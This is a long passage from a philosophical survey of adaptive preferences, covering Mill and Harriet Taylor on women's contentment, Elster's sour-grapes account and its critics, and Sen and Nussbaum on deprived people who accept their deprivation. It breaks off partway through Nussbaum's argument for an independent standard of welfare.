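# Adaptive preferences and whether people's endorsement of their own culture can be trusted

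## Why approval of one's own culture is both needed and suspect

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because the preferred option is available and the alternatives are not. A girl whose village has no school for girls may grow up thinking that schooling is not worth having. Philosophers and economists have argued about such preferences since the early 1980s, mainly because much of economics and a fair amount of political theory measure what is good for people by what they want. If people in bad circumstances come to want only what they can get, their circumstances look fine by that measure.

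The problem applies to whole ways of life as well as single wants. People often approve of the culture they grew up in, but they judge it by ideas of decency, success and fairness that they learned from it. It is therefore unclear whether their approval is a reason to think the culture serves them well.

### Preference, endorsement and culture

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not they can act on it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. Some economists, following Paul Samuelson, use the word more narrowly, for whatever a person's choices reveal. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), objects that actions have to be interpreted. An observer who sees a woman stay in a marriage cannot tell what she prefers without some idea of what she was aiming at. The narrow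 usage also excludes wishes that people never act on, which are exactly the wishes they lose when they adapt.

Endorsement is a person's approval of their own preferences, way of life or culture. A person can have a preference without endorsing it, as a smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he did not. Endorsement is reflective if it survives the person's own critical thought about what they approve of and why. For example, a woman who has never imagined any other way of arranging marriages may endorse the local way. Her endorsement becomes reflective if she still approves after considering who gains from it and how she came to like it.

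Culture, in the broad sense used here, is the beliefs, values and practices that people get from one another. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* counts any socially learned information as culture, including beliefs, attitudes, skills, norms and institutional rules. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whose definition Sperber and Claidière quote in *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), add that the information must be able to affect what people do. Culture therefore includes standards of judgement as well as customs, and a child learns both together, often from the same people.

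### Why ask the members at all

The obvious way to find out whether a culture serves its members is to ask them. One good reason to take their approval seriously is that doing so respects them as adults whose views of their own lives count, and gives everyone's wishes equal weight. Subjective welfarism takes this furthest, holding that all existing preferences count equally in deciding what is good for people or what society should do. Nussbaum contrasts it with what she calls platonism, the view that people's wanting something has basically no bearing on whether it is good. She finds few pure examples of either, but the economist John Harsanyi started close to welfarism with his principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that the only ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual is that individual's own wants.

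People also know things about their own lives that nobody else knows. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that the most ordinary man or woman understands their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the case. Mill concluded that others may advise and exhort a person about matters that concern only that person, but the person remains "the final judge".

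Mill also worried about where outsiders get their standards. He thought that when a public interferes with private conduct, it usually acts on little more than its own distaste. People across southern Europe sincerely regarded a married clergy as unchaste and disgusting. Protestants would not have accepted being judged by those feelings, and Mill saw no principle that would let them impose their own feelings on others. Asking a culture's members what they think of it is a way to keep outsiders' tastes out of the judgment.

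These reasons are strong enough that even critics of subjective welfarism rarely give up on approval. Nussbaum, one such critic, thinks a desire carries some weight simply because a person has it. She objects that welfarists treat people as collections of unexamined desires, when real people rank their desires and distrust some of them. Her objection suggests that reflective endorsement is the better test, but the following argument casts doubt on this form of approval.

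### The argument

1. We should judge a culture good for its members if they approve of it on reflection.
2. The culture supplied the standards they reflect with.
3. A test gives little information when the thing under test produces the result.
4. So the members' approval gives little information about whether the culture is good for them.

Premise 3 is about evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of people approve of their culture where it serves them well, and 90 per cent approve where it serves them badly, because every culture teaches its members to approve. An observer who is 50 per cent confident that a culture is good, and then meets one member who approves, should become about 51 per cent confident. If the member disapproves, confidence should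 fall to about 33 per cent, since disapproval is twice as common under a bad culture. On these figures, one member's disapproval is much stronger evidence than one member's approval. The conclusion is not that the culture is bad, since the observer should expect roughly the same level of approval either way.

Lawyers and economists have met the same difficulty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in work that Nussbaum draws on, argues that if legal rules help to create people's preferences, those preferences cannot by themselves justify the rules. Part of his evidence is the endowment effect, in which people value an item more when they own it and might have to give it up than when they might buy it. Rules about who first owns an item therefore change what people say it is worth. *Endogenous preferences* (2023), a paper in the journal *Constitutional Political Economy*, examines whether economists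 can still assess welfare by preferences that are unstable, depend on context and adapt.

Writers who resist the argument or want to limit it dispute different parts of it. Amartya Sen and Nussbaum, writing about deprived people who accept their deprivation, attack premise 1, that approval should settle whether a way of life is good. Premise 2, that people's standards come from their culture, is partly an empirical claim. Psychologists have tested how far people come to approve of what they cannot change, and several philosophers suspect that much apparent approval is something else, such as fear or a sensible choice among poor options.

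Philosophers have mostly criticized premise 3, the claim about tests. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who calls the grapes he cannot reach sour, Jon Elster questions only one way of forming wants, so his account supports a narrower premise. Theorists of autonomy ask whether a standard that came from outside can still become a person's own. Others ask whether the cause of a belief is ever enough to discredit it. One can also accept rough versions of all three premises but dispute the step to 4, arguing that approval is more informative in some conditions than in others.

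### Mill on the education of women

The argument is much older than the term "adaptive preference". In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill attacked the legal subordination of wives to husbands at a time when nearly everyone thought it natural. He conceded that custom and general feeling should count as conclusive against him "unless I can show that my judge has been tampered with", that is, unless he could show that the feeling had causes other than the soundness of the arrangement.

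Mill argued that the spread of men's rule over women would have been some evidence in its favour if societies had also tried women's rule, equality and various mixtures, and had then settled on men's rule because people lived best under it. But nobody had tried the alternatives, so people could not judge from experience which arrangement was better. In his account, men had been physically stronger and had held women in bondage, and the law had turned that fact into a right.

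Mill then turns to the objection that matters most here, that women accept the arrangement and do not complain. He first denies that this is true. Women had protested in print ever since they had been able to publish, and many thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. In his view the silence of the rest proved little, because complaining was dangerous. A wife who proved in court that her husband had injured her went back into his power afterwards. He adds that people under a long-established power never begin by attacking the power itself, but complain only of its abuses. The commons whom Simon de Montfort first summoned to Parliament asked for relief from arbitrary taxes and did not think of dismissing ministers.

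Mill has a different explanation for women who are sincerely content. "Men do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments." Other masters relied on fear, but men wanted willing subjects in their own homes, so they used education. In his account, women were naturally attracted to men, wives depended on their husbands for every pleasure and privilege, and women could usually gain social standing only through men. Being attractive to men therefore became the main aim of a girl's upbringing, and men presented meekness and the surrender of her own will as a large part of what made a woman attractive. Mill suggests that if every young serf had grown up hoping above all for the personal favour of some lord, nearly everyone would now take the difference between serfs and lords for a fact of human nature. On this account, the women's contentment is real, but it cannot justify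 the arrangement because the arrangement produced it.

Much of this had appeared eighteen years earlier, in *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851). Almost all its first readers thought Mill had written it, but he later credited it to his wife, Harriet Taylor. The essay answers the objection that women do not want emancipation by observing that custom deadens people's resistance to degradation, and that women had even learned to regard their own as an honour. Taylor adds that if women naturally preferred dependence, no law would be needed to keep them in it. This doesn't quite follow, because a law might exist to restrain a minority, in which case it would show only that the preference was not universal. But nobody can find out how large that minority is while the law closes the other options, and this is enough to undermine the claim that women do not want emancipation.

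Her comparison with Asia is weaker. She argues that if contentment justifies the position of European women, it equally justifies the seclusion of Asian women, who take pride in it. This will persuade a reader who is already sure that seclusion is bad, but in that passage she gives no reason that a woman who valued her seclusion would have to accept.

Mill thought that men knew almost nothing about women's nature because they had only ever seen it under subjection. He compared it to a tree kept half in a vapour bath and half in snow, whose owners believe that it grew that way by itself. He considered the testimony women had given so far scanty and mostly "suborned", but he still thought that women should settle the question themselves rather than have somebody else decide for them. They should do so by their own experience once they were free to try other lives, an idea close to his better-known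 test of experienced judges. So he kept members' approval as the test, but rejected the approval women gave at the time because of the conditions that had produced it.

Mill was also more reluctant to interfere than his diagnosis might suggest. In *On Liberty*, he discussed Mormon polygamy, which he detested. He attributed the wives' consent to customs found throughout the world, which taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so that many would rather be one of several wives than not marry at all. He still considered their marriages as voluntary as any others. He denied that any other community had a right to force the Mormons to be civilised, provided that the dissatisfied were free to leave and those who suffered under the law did not ask for outside help. Doubts about people's approval do not by themselves justify overruling them.

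### Rational, one's own, good for the person

Critics of adaptive preferences might ask any of three questions about a woman in Mill's England who wants above all to marry, and the answers may differ.

They might be asking whether her preference is rational. According to Nussbaum, Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The woman's preference could easily pass this test. With the professions closed to her, marriage may well be her best option, and careful reasoning would lead her to the same preference.

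The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a stricter test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Under this test, a desire is irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated reflection on established facts. Brandt expected it to remove aversions that people learn from their culture but would never have formed from experience, such as a horror of collecting garbage or of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that an untaught child might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice, so if the test removes whatever people had to learn from their culture, it removes those too.

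Whether the preference is the woman's own is a separate question, which depends on how she came to have it and how she regards it now. A sensible wish to marry may come from her upbringing, and she may never have had the chance to examine it. Origins can also make a preference look less like a person's own than it is. A footnote in *On Liberty* describes the Parsees, Persian refugees who settled in western India. Hindu rulers tolerated them on condition that they ate no beef, and later Muslim rulers on condition that they ate no pork. Their religion required neither rule. Obedience became "second nature", and their descendants kept both rules as a custom of their own. It is not at all obvious that a Parsee who cherishes this custom today has somebody else's preference.

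It is also not obvious that the diet harms the Parsees, and so whether satisfying the preference is bad for them. Nussbaum cites Sen's remark that when people cannot get the nourishment they need, the failure matters in itself, and not only because they are dissatisfied. It still matters if they have stopped minding their hunger. By the same reasoning, evidence that a woman's schooling taught her to want submission shows that her wanting it is a poor argument for submission, and perhaps that the want is not fully hers. It does not show that submission is bad for her. Mill needed a view of what a good human life requires to show that, and he took it from his theory of liberty and equality.

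## Sour grapes: Elster's account of wants that shrink to fit the options

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took his model of an adaptive preference from the fable of the fox and the grapes. In La Fontaine's version, which Elster quotes at the start of the title chapter of *Sour grapes*, a starving fox declares the grapes too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this was not better than complaining. Elster can agree that it was better for the fox, but he is concerned about anyone who uses the fox's new opinion of the grapes to decide who should get them.

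He first made the argument in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection that Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams edited. The book chapter is a slightly different version of that essay.

### How a want shrinks

The process starts when a person wants something they cannot have. The want is unpleasant and does not go away by itself. Elster compares the discomfort to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their attitudes clash. Eventually the person comes to think less of the option, and its absence stops hurting. They do not choose this change and usually do not notice it. Elster says that it happens "behind my back" and attributes it to a drive rather than a desire, since the fox stops wanting the grapes without wishing to stop.

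Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from other ways of dealing with disappointment using the example of a man who fails to get a promotion. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. This is rationalisation, which is related to wishful thinking, because he has the facts wrong and a frank colleague could correct him. He may instead decide that the top job isn't worth having. This is an adaptive preference, because he now values the job less though his beliefs about it haven't changed. Or he may notice that he is unhappy and arrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows. Elster calls this character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's wants to fit what is possible. All three responses relieve frustration, so an observer who sees only a contented employee cannot tell which one occurred.

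By this standard the fox is an awkward example, because he is wrong about the grapes. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, observes that a fox who simply stopped wanting them would have made no mistake. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, thinks the fox still qualifies. The fox believes the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, which is no evidence that they are, and other people change their wants for the same bad reason.

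Learning also changes what people want. Elster takes up Sen's remark that a farm labourer may be reluctant to leave for better-paid work in the city but prefer the city once he has moved. If he prefers it because he has learned what city life is like, Elster gives the new preference more weight than the old one, since the labourer now knows both ways of life. He gives it no such priority if the labourer has merely resigned himself to the city. In practice, resignation wears off when the labourer goes back to the farm, but knowledge normally does not. Elster admits that this is a rough guide, because addictions can also be irreversible. He also doubts that more experience is always better. People who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between city and country, but he thinks they would have less substance as persons.

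In precommitment, people restrict their own options because of what they already want. Some couples marry so that neither can leave on a whim, while others refuse to marry because they want to be certain that they love each other and are not just making the best of being unable to leave. Elster sees no way to get both assurances. He adds that a couple who married to protect their love may later love each other only because they are married, so that precommitment has turned into adaptation without either of them noticing.

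The distinction between adaptation and manipulation matters most for judging a culture. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested in 1974 that the supreme exercise of power is to give other people the desires one wants them to have. Elster grants that contented subjects suit their rulers, but denies that this explains why they are content. He follows Paul Veyne, a historian of authority in the ancient world, who thought rulers could not produce such attitudes deliberately. Elster thinks subjects adapt because they cannot bear permanent frustration. They may even invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, though they did not create the oppression itself.

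Here Elster disagrees with Mill, who thought that men had used education to make women willing subjects. Both explanations could be true of the same woman, and either would make her contentment poor evidence. But if Elster is right, failing to find a manipulator does not show that her contentment can be trusted.

### Signs that a want has adapted

Elster thinks that adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could have. Subjects who could simply put up with their rulers glorify them instead. This happens partly because people misjudge their chances. Where hardly anyone rises in the world, people tend to believe that nobody can, so they limit their wants more than they need to. Someone who deliberately plans their character can aim for an exact fit. The planner also tends to work on the options that remain, whereas adaptation usually means disparaging the ones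 that are gone. A man in a disappointing marriage may adapt by dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may plan his character by learning to appreciate his wife's good points.

These are empirical claims, and Elster offers little evidence for them beyond Veyne's history. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) complains that nobody had tested the claim about overshooting, and that mixed cases would make it hard to test. For example, a soldier may ask for a posting to the front in the hope that combat will make him brave. If he then becomes excessively indifferent to danger, he has both planned his character and adapted to his circumstances, so his case counts neither for nor against Elster.

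Elster tentatively proposes a more formal sign. When the set of available options changes, a person's strict preference between any two options should not reverse. A preference may become indifference, since people don't need to make fine distinctions among things they can no longer have, and indifference may become a preference when new options appear. But a fox who gives up on grapes should not also start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he previously preferred raspberries.

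Elster's own, much grimmer example is a man sent to a concentration camp. While free, he might rank being a free civilian first, being a prisoner in the camp second and being a camp guard last. Once he is in the camp, he might come to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. This goes beyond learning to tolerate something bad, because he now prefers being a guard, which he used to rank last, to being free.

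Elster's clearest sign shows that a want is not adaptive, and it comes from a dispute about freedom. Isaiah Berlin had argued that freedom cannot just be the ability to do what one wants, because then people could be liberated by conditioning them out of their unsatisfied desires. Elster answers by requiring freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it and knows all this, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Advertising or addiction may still have shaped it, so the condition rules out only adaptation.

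Often nobody can apply this condition, because the alternatives really are closed. Elster then relies on probabilities. The fewer options people have, the more likely they are to have adapted. He is also suspicious when the best option a person can get is the best one they can conceive of. People who want many things they cannot have are evidently not in the habit of adapting, which is some reason to trust their other wants. By this reasoning, if a woman resents her community's marriage customs, her approval of its festivals is more trustworthy than that of a neighbour who finds no fault with anything. This evidence is limited, though, because a person may adapt in one part of life and not in another.

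### The argument against utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, and many of them measure welfare by how far people get what they want. This measure can end up supporting a restriction just because the restriction changed what people want. Suppose a fox rates a bunch of grapes at 10 and a rival rates it at 3, so the grapes should go to the fox. But a fence keeps him out, and after some weeks he rates them at 2. An official who now asks both animals will get sincere answers and conclude that the rival wants the grapes more and that the fence does the fox little harm.

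Suppose instead that both animals start at 6, and that whichever one the official fences out drops to 2. The official could then build either fence, conduct the survey and conclude that the fence was the right one. Holton makes the general point that if people's preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so their satisfaction cannot help anyone choose between policies.

A utilitarian can answer that the official should have compared whole situations, each with the wants the animals would have in it. If the fox would recover his appetite once the fence came down, the choice in the first example is between 10 for the fox and 3 for the rival, and the fence should go. In the 1982 essay, Elster accepts that cardinal utilitarians can make this kind of comparison, because they think satisfaction comes in amounts that one can add up across people. Ordinal utilitarians cannot,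 because they use only people's rankings and have no way to say whether the fox's ranking from before the fence or the one from after it should count.

Elster designed his main case, the Industrial Revolution in Britain, to challenge both. He compares pre-industrial society, the industrial society that replaced it, and a possible third society in which people enjoyed more of the benefits of industry. He gives no figures, but the invented ones below fit his assumptions. They show how satisfied people would be in each society, given the wants they had before or after the change.

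| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society as it was | Industrial society with greater benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants before industry | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Wants after industry | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people have a utility level of 8 and would not choose to live any other way. Afterwards they are at 5, long for the society that would put them at 9, and would hate to go back. The ordinal utilitarian faces two contradictory rankings and cannot recommend either, while the cardinal utilitarian has to say that industrialisation was a mistake because people fell from 8 to 5.

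Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks people had been content with little because they had adapted to having little, and that the new wants made them more autonomous as well as more frustrated. He sides with Friedrich Engels, who wrote that the old rural life was cosily romantic but unworthy of human beings. Elster denies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, he says, one could solve social problems by issuing tranquillisers.

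Elster is less worried about people with the opposite habit, who want whatever they lack. He borrows a numerical example in which such a person has two goods and accepts any exchange that gives him more of the one he is short of. This person starts with ½ of the first good and 1½ of the second, and swaps them for ¾ and ½, then for ¼ and ¾, then for ⅜ and ¼. Each exchange looks like an improvement to him, but his total falls from 2 to ⅝. Curing him would make him both more autonomous and better off, whereas curing the fox might only make it miserable, so adaptation forces a choice between autonomy and welfare.

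Elster points out a gap in his own argument from the Industrial Revolution. He assumes that people were frustrated because they wanted more, but they may have been frustrated because they expected too much. A well-known study of American soldiers had found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that good chances had led to excessive hopes, while Elster suggests that they may have freed the men from adaptive preferences. If something like Merton's explanation holds for industrial workers, a utilitarian can dismiss their frustration as the product of false beliefs. Elster replies that a moral theory should not depend on facts of this kind, and that even a realistic hope of improvement can make people acutely dissatisfied. He admits he has "less than perfect confidence" in both replies.

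Mongin found a different problem, which is that Elster's two tests give opposite results in his most important case. Elster treats the workers' new wants as a release from adaptation because what they now most want is something they cannot get. But they preferred the old society to the new one before industrialization and the new one to the old afterwards, a reversal that Elster's formal condition rules out. Mongin also doubts that pre-industrial people could have ranked an industrial society that none of them had seen.

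I think the formal condition is the one we have to give up, because anyone who learns something important about two options may reverse their ranking of them.

 A reversal is a good reason to ask how someone came to change their mind, but it cannot show by itself that they adapted.

### Adaptation and character planning

Elster approves of character planning. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have may become happier without losing any autonomy. But the Stoic and the fox both want less because they cannot have more, so Elster needs a clear way to tell them apart. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three different ways of doing this in Elster's writing and rejects all of them.

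Elster sometimes says that adaptation is a purely causal process, whereas character planning is deliberate. Colburn objects that deliberate planning also has causes, unless planners are exempt from physical causation, which Elster does not argue. Elsewhere Elster stresses that adaptation is unconscious. But most wants form unconsciously, including the wants for food and sleep, and hardly anyone thinks that hunger threatens a person's autonomy.

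Colburn spends longest on Elster's remark that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order wants, which are wants about one's own wants, shape planned ones. Colburn tests the idea on an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband wants to have only obedient desires, and this leads her, without her knowing it, to suppress her wish not to wash the dishes. If Elster's distinction is right, she is planning her character. But she may want to be obedient only because a chauvinistic society offers so little to an independent woman, in which case her higher-order want would also be a case of sour grapes.

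Colburn proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, which can explain what a person wants only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Viewers who find out about the frames may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may come to see the want as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox cannot think that the grapes are sour while knowing that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. The Stoic and the hungry person are not under covert influence, because the Stoic knows why he wants less, and a person can understand hunger and still be hungry.

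This distinction is better than any of Elster's, but Colburn goes too far when he says that adaptation is always covert. A woman may lose interest in medicine after failing the entrance examination, without having planned to, and still have no wish to be a doctor even though she knows that the failure is the reason. Colburn would have to say that her preference is not adaptive, which comes close to making his claim true by definition. He also concedes that his proposal will not persuade people who reject his conception of autonomy, on which autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision.

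### Whether adapting is irrational

Nussbaum objects in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that much adaptation is healthy. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and most of those who hope to be opera stars settle for something else, and they are better off for doing so.

Part of this objection disappears once we ask what the person is comparing. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to compose great music, with philosophy as her second choice and law as her third. She finds she lacks the talent to compose and goes into philosophy. She preferred philosophy to law all along, so this preference is not adaptive in any interesting sense. It would be adaptive if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer. An adult who has given up on opera but still thinks it would have been glorious has likewise changed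 her plans without changing her ranking. Similarly, a fox who gives up on the grapes because reaching them would take an exhausting climb may like them as much as ever. Enoch concludes that clean cases of adaptation are harder to find than one might expect.

Some people do change their ranking, though, and Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the resulting preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Preferences are generally sensitive to people's past choices, and he thinks we should presume that adaptive ones are rational. He separates the good ones from the bad roughly by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He resists the view that someone who aims very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life.

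Bruckner acknowledges that he has not settled how much reflection is enough. People can reflect and still endorse plainly irrational preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. His test works well for the musician, whose failure as a composer need not have changed her idea of a worthwhile life, but badly for Friedman's obedient wife, who would endorse her obedience on reflection because she has learned to value it.

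Enoch agrees that adapting is often wise and may be an important means of survival for people living under oppression. He nevertheless finds something irrational in it. A person ordinarily has reason to want a thing because of what is good about it, not because of the benefits of wanting it. If someone offers you a large sum to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. The musician is in a similar position if she comes to rank philosophy above a composer's life because her old ambition was making her unhappy. She will feel better, but she has discovered nothing about music or philosophy that would justify the new ranking.

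Many philosophers would say that the musician has responded to the wrong kind of reason, although Enoch notes that the general principle is controversial. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues instead that people go wrong by changing the content of the reasons that support their new preference. Enoch thinks the musician's preference is irrational in one respect but may still be the best one for her to have. He does not think that she is necessarily to blame, or that her preference has an autonomy deficit, meaning a respect in which it is less than fully her own. He attributes that deficit only to adaptive preferences that injustice has helped to cause.

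Enoch's diagnosis also explains why adaptation matters when people testify about their own lives. If the fox rates the grapes at 2 because it hurts to want them, he would have done so whether they were sweet or sour, so his rating is no evidence either way. For the same reason, a villager who dismisses city life because he could never move there is a poor witness against the city. He may still be an excellent witness to what the village is like, since on Elster's account adaptation mainly lowers people's opinion of what they cannot have. His claim that the village is a good place to live is therefore more trustworthy than his claim that it is the best.

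Nobody can tell from the villager's words alone whether he has adapted, because a man who had lived in the city and disliked it might say the same thing. Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", meaning that one has to find out how a person came by a preference to know how much weight it should have. His own account covers only cases that begin with a want the person had and could not satisfy. A girl who grew up without ever imagining that she might go to school has had no such want. Enoch remarks that it is unclear whether Elster's original concept applies to people raised under oppression, who have since become the central examples in the debate.

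## Deprived people who accept their deprivation: Sen and Nussbaum

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, did the most to bring into the debate people raised in deprivation, like the girl who never imagined going to school. He wanted a way to compare how well different people live, and he saw that some of the worst off do not complain.

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) considers the usual view in economics, that people live well to the extent that they have utility. Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or whatever people's choices reveal. Sen's counterexample to the pleasure version is a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. The man's happiness is worth having, but it does not give him a high standard of living.

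Desire does little better, because people without hope want very little. Sen writes that the defeated and the downtrodden "come to lack the courage to desire" what luckier people desire with ease, though they may value these things as much as anyone. A person can sensibly say that she still values something and has learned to be happy without it. The fox, by contrast, comes to think less of the grapes. Lost hope should also be easier to detect. A woman who has only lost hope might tell a trusted friend what she would want if she thought she could have it, while a woman who has never known anything else may have no such wish to share.

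Sen is especially concerned with comparisons between people. Suppose a landowner badly wants a second car, while a labourer's wife would quite like a latrine but has never expected one. An official who goes by strength of desire will help the landowner. The economist Lionel Robbins had doubted that anyone could make such comparisons scientifically. Sen thinks people can make them, but that the results are biased against those who have learned to ask for little. He would have the official look instead at people's functionings, meaning what they actually do and are, such as being well nourished, and their capabilities, meaning the functionings they are able to achieve.

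Nussbaum observes that Sen's idea of adaptation is wider than Elster's because it includes people who have lived with deprivation all their lives and never gave up a want, but it is also narrower. The cases Sen focuses on all concern basic goods, so he is not concerned with a short man who gives up his dream of basketball stardom.

### How acceptance helps inequality to last

Many of Sen's examples are women in poor families. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the observation that a typical woman in rural India would not understand a question about her own welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars had concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that women's perceptions vary even within these societies, and can change sharply when women take paid work or become involved in politics.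 A woman can also be ill or undernourished without having a view about her welfare.

Sen used population figures as evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of their own life. India had about 93 women for every 100 men, and Africa had about 102. With Africa's ratio and the same number of men, India would have had about 30 million more women. Sen linked the shortfall to social and economic inequalities between the sexes, which affect who gets food and medical attention.

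Sen also argues that acceptance helps to cause the deprivation. Members of a household gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over how to divide work, food and medical care. In John Nash's bargaining model, each side's share depends partly on how it would fare if the two failed to agree, so a wife who could not support herself tends to settle for less. Sen adds that she also tends to get less if she places little value on her own well-being or if the family thinks she contributes little. A wife who thinks only of the family's welfare may therefore end up with less food and care than she needs. Getting less education and paid work then weakens her position in the next round of bargaining, and the pattern can pass to the next generation.

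Sen specifies only the direction of these effects, not a full model. His regional evidence is suggestive. In Punjab and Haryana, where women did little paid work outside the home, there were 87 or 88 women for every 100 men. In four southern states, where women earned more outside the home, there were between 96 and 103. Other differences between north and south could explain part of this. But if Sen is right about the mechanism, women's acceptance of the arrangement can't be used to defend it, because that acceptance helps keep it going.

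### The health survey near Calcutta

The best-known figures in this debate come from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. It covered many widows and widowers. According to Nussbaum, who takes the figures from Sen, 45.6 per cent of the widowers rated their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective of the two ratings. The original source is probably Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), the institute's report on its fieldwork at Singur.

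Sen's explanation is that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation. Widows in India tend to have particularly poor health and nutrition, so one would expect them to rate their health as worse than the widowers did. However, this compares the widows' answers with the health of widows in general. Nussbaum cites no medical examination of the people who answered and does not say how many people were in either group.

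The two groups may also have differed in age. In *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, Jensen reports that in the 1990s about 55 per cent of Indian women aged sixty and over were widows, while only about 15 per cent of the men were widowers. One reason is that husbands were about six years older than their wives. If the same was true in 1944, many of the widows in the survey may have lost their husbands fairly young and been younger and healthier than the widowers. This could account for some of the gap, but it is harder to believe that only one widow in forty was in less than good health a year after a famine.

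The widowers' answers may also have distorted the comparison. Nussbaum remarks that people who are used to being looked after may be unusually discontented once they lose the person who did it. We cannot tell from the two percentages how much of the gap comes from widows complaining too little and how much from widowers complaining too much. Figures for married men and women in the same villages would help. Some widows may also have felt ill but not wanted to tell an interviewer.

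Even if the widows were sincere and mistaken, their answers were beliefs about their health, not preferences. A widow who calls her poor health good may want to be healthy as much as anyone. The economist Christopher Bliss, whom Nussbaum cites as a strong defender of subjective welfarism, allows experts to correct people who do not realise how unhealthy they are. He could say that a doctor should examine the widows, tell them the results and then ask what they want. So the survey does not refute his kind of welfarism.

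Sen's example of the widows casts doubt on people's testimony about their own lives. People who adapt in the way Elster describes can still report fairly accurately on the life they have. But if Sen is right, people who have been deprived for long enough may misjudge even the state of their own bodies, because they have come to regard it as normal.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

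Nussbaum draws her main examples from women she talked to in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, which came with depending on a man and leaving her own family to live in his home. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left him, and later she and another woman, Kokila, spent much of their time helping battered women report their cases and pressing the police to act.

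Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't complain or protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children from her own wages, and she also did all the housework. She didn't see this as wrong either. But she was not submissive in everything, and Nussbaum describes her as a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

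In the desert outside Mahabubnagar, Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this. They did not think they were malnourished or that their surroundings were unhealthy, because they knew no other way of living. After the programme, they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked about the biggest change in their lives, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

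Nussbaum thinks that Jayamma and the Mahabubnagar women had to learn both that their situation was bad and to see themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad, so she had only the second lesson to learn. This makes her a strange example of an adaptive preference, because she wanted the violence to end all along and only later came to believe that her husband was wronging her. Nussbaum seems to notice the problem, since she wonders in passing whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse.

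Learning either lesson can make people less content. The Mahabubnagar women's discontent rose sharply, and they began to fight for their rights before they were in a decent state of health. An official who judged the programme by their satisfaction might then have concluded that it had harmed them. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife tells her husband that the doctor was wrong to think the women's filthy quarters caused constant pain, because neglect does not seem unjust to people who think little of themselves.

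Nussbaum spoke to the women in Mahabubnagar after the programme had reached them, so her account of how they used to feel depends on memories that the programme may have influenced. A sceptic could go further and say that the programme simply replaced one set of borrowed standards with another. Nussbaum needs a reason to call the change an improvement, and she tries to give one in her wider argument.

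### The argument for an independent standard

Nussbaum wants to know which preferences should guide a society when it chooses its basic political principles. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If all existing preferences count equally, nobody can criticise an unjust arrangement that people have come to accept.
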